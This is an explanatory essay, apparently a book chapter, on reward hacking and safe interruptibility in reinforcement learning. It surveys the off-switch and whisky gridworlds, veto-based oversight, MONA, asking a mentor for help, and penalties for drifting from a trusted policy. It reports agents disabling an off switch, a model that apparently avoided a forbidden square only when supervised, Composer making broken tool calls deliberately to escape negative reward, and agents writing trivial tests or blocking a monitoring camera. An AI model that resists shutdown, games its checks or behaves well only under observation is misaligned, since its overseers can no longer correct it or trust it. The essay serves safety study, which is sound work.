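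### The off switch and the whisky

Two small grid worlds introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show a drawback of ignoring interventions. In the off-switch test, an agent loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal worth 50. It has to pass a square that stops it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button off the main route disables this mechanism.

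According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an uninterrupted agent scores 42 points by the direct route and 38 if it goes to press the button. An interrupted agent loses about 100 points, so the direct route averages about −29. Pressing the button therefore scores far higher, even though the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents on this task. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the action that was executed instead of the one the agent had proposed. Langlois and Everitt found the same split in their own version of the task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did.

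In the other test, the agent is walking towards gold worth 50 points and can drink some whisky on the way for another 5. Once it has drunk the whisky, 90 per cent of its moves are random, so the sensible policy is to walk round the flask. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did so, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they valued the rest of the journey as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. These results were the reverse of those for the off switch.

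| Algorithm | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

No algorithm passed both the interruption test and the drunkenness test, because none could distinguish a human interruption from drunkenness. Both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. For the same reason, an agent that cannot learn from being overruled also cannot learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

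Leike and colleagues had explained such results by whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of the best possible policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own chosen policy and still ignores interventions. Small details of an algorithm can also matter. Rainbow usually learns from several executed steps at once, but Leike and colleagues had to turn this feature off because with it the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

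Langlois and Everitt suggest passing both tests by choosing which action the algorithm records. Q-learning ignores the intervention if it records the executed action, but takes it into account if it records the action the agent proposed, because the intervention then becomes part of how the world responds to that action. A designer could therefore record executed actions at the off switch and proposed actions after the whisky. This works only when the intervention depends on the proposed action alone, so it would not work for the supervisor in the three-state experiment, who judged how the agent would behave somewhere else.

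### Where language models fit

Developers commonly train language models with policy gradients, which adjust the chosen policy directly. In simplified form, the change to the model's parameters θ after an action is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(a | s),

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the recorded action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

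One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) explains that GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares their total rewards, without learning a separate estimate of future value. If a veto lowers an attempt's total reward, GRPO uses the lower total in the comparison. This suggests that GRPO is closer to direct reward maximisation than to Q-learning, so a model trained with it could learn to avoid vetoes.

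There is little direct evidence for this inference. A2C's behaviour at the off switch supports it, and Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm of this kind could be fixed so easily.

An extra experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows why policy gradients should not be equated with reward maximisation. They gave an agent three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a rule that tended to execute whichever actions the agent made least likely. The evolution strategy earned 0.55 on average by learning to favour the worst action, so that the rule usually executed a better one. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, split its choices between the two better actions and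 earned −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of the off-switch and whisky grids without training them on either. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on safety in the off-switch grid because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it. After being shut down, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

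Çağatan and Zhao did use GRPO in a related grid, where an agent loses 30 points for crossing a forbidden square, but only if a supervisor is present, as in half of the episodes. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached an average reward of about 40. Its safety score, which deducts the 30 points for every crossing, supervised or not, was about 25. An agent that crossed the square in every episode could have averaged at most 35, and one that crossed only when unsupervised would be expected to show a gap of 15 between its reward and its safety score. The figures therefore suggest that the model learned to avoid the square only under supervision, although Çağatan and Zhao do not draw that conclusion and the run stopped before training had converged. The supervisor penalized actions rather than vetoing them, but an agent subject to vetoes could learn to depend on an overseer's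 presence in the same way.

### What to record when an action is blocked

Developers have to decide how training should treat a blocked attempt. Suppose a language model attempts a task eight times. In four attempts, it does honest work and earns a reward of 4 each time. In the other four, it tries an exploit worth 10. The overseer misses one of these and blocks three, substituting honest work that also earns 4. A simplified version of GRPO gives each attempt an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average.

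| Record of each blocked attempt | Group average | Advantage of the missed exploit | Advantage of each honest attempt | Total advantage of all recorded exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed exploit, with a reward of 4 | 4.75 | +5.25 | −0.75 | +3 |
| The proposed exploit, with a penalty of −10 | −0.5 | +10.5 | +4.5 | −18 |
| Nothing | 5.2 | +4.8 | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| The substituted honest work, with a reward of 4 | 4.75 | +5.25 | −0.75 | +5.25 |

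This hypothetical example shows how much the record can matter. Only the penalty discourages the exploit. The other three choices encourage it and discourage honest work, even though the overseer caught three out of four exploits.

Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing histories in which an agent was interrupted is likely to bias what it learns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a version of this problem at the software company Cursor. When training its coding model, Composer, the company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken requests as negative examples. Dropping blocked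 attempts can work better if the detector misses nothing, and in the monitor experiments with perfect labels it left only a little hacking.

Recording the substituted action is common advice in robotics and control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates returns, learn from the executed action. But a policy-gradient method assumes that its data came from the current policy, and a substituted action did not. *CommonPower* (2024), a framework for controlling electricity grids, notes that this mismatch can cause problems for such algorithms and offers a penalty for corrected actions. The agent also learns little about what it did wrong. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that once a safety filter takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, and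 several unsafe choices may lead to the same correction.

Even a perfect overseer would not make the model stop proposing the exploit unless blocked attempts carried a penalty. All eight attempts in the example would earn 4, so every advantage would be zero and the model would keep proposing the exploit as often as before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) considers recording either the safe action or the blocked one, and concludes that the safeguard must stay on after training in either case.

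However, the penalty also lowers the group average, which gives the missed exploit an advantage of 10.5, the highest in the table. If the missed attempt looked just like the three blocked ones, their combined advantage of −28.5 would outweigh it. If it differed in some way that the model could repeat, training could discourage the blocked version and strengthen the missed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a similar danger, that training may encourage unsafe but rewarding behaviour when the safeguard's safety estimates are uncertain. It adds a penalty for policies that the safeguard rates as unsafe, but this would not help with an exploit that the safeguard confidently rates as safe.

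HIRL recorded the proposed action with a penalty. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this made the veto part of the environment, and any of the algorithms would learn to take the veto into account. The Pong agents could therefore learn to avoid the forbidden zone, and the Road Runner agent could learn which deaths the Blocker missed.

Switching to Q-learning and recording executed actions might not have saved the Road Runner experiment. An agent that ignored the Blocker would value every profitable death equally, blocked or not, so it would have no reason to prefer the top corner. But it could learn the value of the blocked deaths only if the Blocker sometimes let them happen. If the Blocker reliably stopped deaths on the open road and missed those in the corner, the agent would collect evidence only about the corner and would probably learn to go there.

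## Approving understood plans instead of blocking bad ones

An overseer who allows whatever looks harmless will allow exploits they do not recognise, however carefully they watch. The main alternative is to block actions by default and allow only those the overseer has a reason to approve. The overseer can then reject an action without having to find anything wrong with it.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

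Suppose an agent has 1,000 commands available, and its overseer has examined 100 of them and judged 90 safe and 10 harmful. With a list of forbidden commands, the agent can use the 90 judged safe and the 900 that nobody has examined, while a list of permitted commands limits it to the 90. If 9 of the unexamined commands are exploits, the forbidden list leaves all 9 available. The permitted list blocks them, but it also blocks 891 legitimate commands, some of which may be very useful.

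A permitted list also deals with the nearest unblocked strategy, since a close variant of a forbidden action stays blocked until somebody adds it to the permitted list. A veto acts as a forbidden list if the overseer blocks only what looks wrong, and as a permitted list if they block everything they do not understand.

Lists of permitted actions suit environments that people know well. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent managing a data centre's workload, which may act freely within a safe range. They expect this approach to fail for general-purpose agents, because there are usually many ways to reach any outcome in the real world, and it is hard to draw a safe boundary around them.

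An agent can also cheat using only single actions on a permitted list. The imaginary agent that cheated on the house-price test copied some files, renamed a folder and trained a program, all of which would be on any sensible list. To stop that agent, the overseer would have to require approval of its reasons for taking those actions.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their method around this problem. They define single-step reward hacking as taking one undesired action that receives a high reward, such as a chatbot flattering its user in a single reply. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two necessary steps, none of which is enough alone. The house-price agent, for example, needed both the copied answers and the training run.

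A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so the distinction depends partly on how developers divide the task. If a model writes a whole program before anything runs, even an elaborate cheat inside that program takes one step.

Multi-step hacks are usually harder for people to catch, partly because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. A long strategy can also lead to situations no human has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried to remove the agent's incentive for multi-step hacks, so that people only have to judge one step at a time, which is easier.

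### How MONA works

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward for it.
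2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's choice of that action using only the sum of those two numbers.

Rewards the agent earns later don't affect how training treats an earlier action. Developers can implement this by cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding the approval to each reward and running a standard algorithm on the result. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

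Suppose that the house-price agent earns 10 for a perfect score and that honest work eventually earns 6. Ordinary training gives copying the answers credit for the 10 that follows, so the agent learns to copy them. Under MONA, copying files earns nothing immediately, and the overseer gives it only 0.5 because a backup seems slightly useful. The overseer gives 3 for studying the data, so the agent learns to do that instead, even though the overseer never noticed that the backup was dangerous.

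Low approval can therefore protect against an exploit where a veto would fail. In NetHack, for example, an overseer would have seen no use in eating a yellow mold, so an agent trained with MONA would have had no reason to learn to do it.

Approval is a form of reward shaping. Unlike a potential-based bonus, it can change the optimal policy, because MONA excludes the later rewards that would cancel it.

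Farquhar and colleagues also used causal diagrams to prove that MONA narrows what an agent has an incentive to control. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward that follows its action. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. It gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later, though it may still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

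### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered difficult cases. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small deduction for length. The setup imitates a future in which people depend on an AI system for part of its own evaluation.

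The obvious exploit is to write easy tests. Suppose the agent can write either varied tests or trivial ones, and all of them are correct. Either set earns 0.1, the most that the test-writing step can contribute. If the program then passes 70 per cent of the varied tests or all of the trivial ones, the totals are 0.8 and 1.1, ignoring the deduction for length, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in either case, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

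The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also affected the test-writing step.

Ordinary training produced strong reward hacking after about 500 steps. On a list-sorting problem, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The length deduction encouraged this, since leaving out the call to Python's sorting function saved eight characters and reduced the deduction by 0.016. Later in training, the agent more often wrote a program that returned a constant.

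The MONA agent kept improving and sorted the list properly. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests each wrote for itself, but higher on good tests neither had seen. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agent did not avoid them merely because it never found them.

The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They did this to leave room for improvement, since Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems. They thought the instruction affected what the model tried during training. The experiment also had only two steps, whereas real agents may take hundreds.

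### Blocking the camera

A small grid world allowed longer sequences of actions. On a four-by-four board, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. There are two boxes, but the designer wants only one in the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can get both boxes in by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view.

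An intended route of 5 moves earns 0.95 and a hack of 15 moves earns 1.85, so ordinary training favours the hack. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that performed the task as intended. Pushing a box in front of the camera earned no point and did not help that policy, so it received less approval than moving towards the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that the DeepMind researchers released on neural-network agents.

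| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that started out hacking every time. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the exploit.

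The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Hacking became more likely as this horizon grew, but an agent with no approval to guide it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking began only at longer horizons. A developer who had not foreseen an exploit would not know how many steps it takes, so they would have to choose a short horizon and depend more on the overseer's foresight.

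That foresight was perfect in the runs reported in the table, because the researchers derived it from a reward that subtracted a point for the second box. When they added a lot of random noise, they could still find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. But random noise is a mild test, and an overseer who consistently overvalued one bad action would be more dangerous.

### Approval that depends on results

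Letting the overseer see what happens next, in order to improve approval, can bring the exploit back. In a further experiment with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model complete the task after each action and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent could no longer set up a hack to finish later itself, but it quickly learned to word its first step in a way that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

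The researchers listed six ways to construct approval, here in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | The overseer must be able to do the whole task |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | The overseer must understand why the action helps |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack will produce it |
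| Finishes the task personally and looks at the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| Lets the agent finish for real | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expected the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing one.

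Approving every action by hand would take as much labour as live oversight, so Heath tried to automate approval in the camera grid. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two predictions was used as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

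An agent that rarely manages to do anything will rarely hack, so this result is weak evidence of safety. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack. An approval model meant to prevent unforeseen exploits would have no such examples, so it would have to learn only from what people consider useful.

### The price of being understood

MONA's most important limit is that it does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with other methods for judging single steps. A veto could be one such method, since overseers are best at catching actions that look wrong by themselves.

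The agent also gives up good strategies that nobody understands. Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because its value surprised even experts. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent performs at least as well as an expert, measured by the written reward, if approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each resulting state. The agent can do better than the expert because it can compare every available action at each step, while the expert may habitually choose a worse one.

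A MONA agent could still carry out a multi-step hack. It might stumble into one whose first step happens to earn immediate reward, or, if it is a language model, it might hack because of tendencies from its earlier training.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, arguing that developers could still detect reward hacks and correct them before serious harm occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that argument, because OpenAI's staff noticed several of the steps but did not stop the agents in time.

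### Asking for help

An overseer under MONA has to judge every step in training, or build something that can. Alternatively, the agent could act alone in familiar situations and ask a person what to do in unfamiliar ones. Saunders wanted something like this for HIRL. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this approach can provably succeed.

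In their model, the agent meets a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so a high average is not enough. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each of 1,000 rounds survives them all only about 37 per cent of the time.

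The first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues proved this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer. An agent that asks in one region learns nothing about the others, so if it seldom asks, it has to guess in most of them.

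The second result is a guarantee. As the run gets longer, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. This requires several things of the mentor and the environment:

- The mentor always answers, and follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and can learn from examples.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.
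- The agent can measure how similar two situations are.

The guarantee does not require a perfect mentor, but if the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe, the agent may cause one too.

The second requirement has a precise form. Let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one. Using the mentor's action from x′ in x may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

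for some constant L. The agent first works out which action it would take, using what it has learned from the mentor. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks. With L = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.02, each mistaken action in a familiar situation raises the risk by at most 1 percentage point. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and a lower threshold makes each one cheaper, at the price of more questions.

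Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. They acknowledged that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T rounds grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions over a million rounds when n is 1, but more than 530,000 when n is 10. Real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

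### An exploit that looks familiar

Asking for help has an advantage over a veto when nobody would recognise the exploit, because the mentor supplies their own idea instead of judging the agent's. If the NetHack agent had asked what to do beside a yellow mold, a mentor would probably have told it to look for the stairs, without needing to know that the mold could produce a false Oracle.

This helps only if the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues do not discuss reward hacking, but their algorithm would allow an exploit that resembled something the mentor had done. The house-price agent's last step, training a program on a folder of examples, would look very much like earlier training runs, so the agent would continue without asking.

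Such a case cannot arise in the theory, which requires similar situations to carry similar risks. Whether they do depends on how the agent represents them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a good representation must treat them as very different. Likewise, a representation that recorded where the files in the folder came from could separate the leaked answers from ordinary examples. But someone would have to know that the files' origin mattered, or the agent would have to learn it. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

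Their agent also never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor, so it has no incentive to look for exploits. An agent that also learned from a score would have an incentive to find actions that the detector wrongly treated as familiar, much as the Road Runner agent found the deaths that its Blocker missed.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A third approach does not require a human to be available. The developer starts with a policy that behaves acceptably and lets the agent improve its score, but penalises it for departing from that policy. Language model developers already do this when they penalise a model for moving away from its original version.

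Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, gave this practice a theoretical basis. They argue that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Inverse reward design similarly relies on a reward only where its designer had tested it. Among human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator to raise the average speed, the cars stopped on the motorway's entry ramps, which let traffic already on the motorway flow freely but left everyone behind them waiting indefinitely.

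Under their definition, a written reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This excludes policies that are mediocre but no worse than the trusted one, and policies optimised for a reward that was never related to the goal. A positive correlation is much easier to achieve than unhackability, which requires that no increase in the written reward ever lowers the true one.

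Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a limit on the damage. Let ΔR be the change in true reward compared with the trusted policy, and ΔP the change in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the trusted policy's. It is the sum of μ²/μ₀ over all combinations of situation and action, minus 1, where μ is the share of time the new policy spends on each combination and μ₀ is the trusted policy's share. If the proxy has risen by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have improved.

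Suppose that r is 0.8 and that the trusted policy spends 1 per cent of its time on some odd behaviour.

| Time the new policy spends on the odd behaviour | χ² | Rise in the proxy needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.06 standard deviations |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 24.3 | 2.95 |

The larger the shift, the more evidence it needs in its favour. Like a permitted list, the bound offers no assurance about completely new behaviour, because μ₀ is zero for anything the trusted policy never does.

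### Closeness in actions and in results

The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations a policy reaches, because small differences in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy learned to save money by giving slightly less insulin than the trusted policy. Each dose looked nearly normal, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Comparing doses would miss this, and an overseer who approved them one at a time might miss it too.

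The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In the language-model environment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
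| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time. The penalty on situations and actions beat the trusted policy in all five environments, while the penalty on actions alone made almost no difference in pandemic control and slightly worsened glucose control. For the language model, which gave a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent, and the last two columns differ only in the distance measure. The last column uses χ², which penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the usual measure.

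Nobody had to describe an exploit to get these results, so they are promising for unforeseen exploits. But the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward, and a developer could not do that. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, and measuring r requires judging the true reward on at least a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour.

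The trusted policy must also be trustworthy. If it sometimes uses an exploit, the agent can use that exploit more often with a moderate penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and calls the trusted policy the "reference policy", a more neutral term.

### What the person must know, and what the agent loses

| Method | What the person must know | Performance lost |
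|---|---|---|
| Veto | Which proposed actions are bad, in time to stop them | Good actions that look bad |
| MONA | How useful each action is likely to be | Good plans whose steps the overseer does not understand |
| Asking for help | A safe action in each unfamiliar situation | Better actions than the mentor's, and the time spent asking |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | An acceptable policy, and how well the reward tracks the goal under it | Good strategies that the trusted policy rarely or never uses |

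An overseer with a veto needs to know how things can go wrong, whereas the other methods mostly require knowing how to do the task well, which people usually understand better. This advantage shrinks when the agent is supposed to do something no person can, because the overseer's approval, the mentor's example and the trusted policy all become poorer guides.

The methods also need this knowledge at different times. Vetoes and requests for help take up a person's time while the agent is acting. Under MONA, the overseer can spend weeks on an approval if training happens offline. A trusted policy needs most of its scrutiny before training begins.

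Performance can fall less than the score does, because a high score may not reflect good performance. The MONA agent did worse than the ordinary agent on its own tests but better on the hidden ones. In glucose control, the policy free to maximise the proxy did about eight times worse than the trusted policy on the true reward. Giving up strange strategies reduces performance most where the score is reliable, as in Go, but there the designer has little need for any of these methods.
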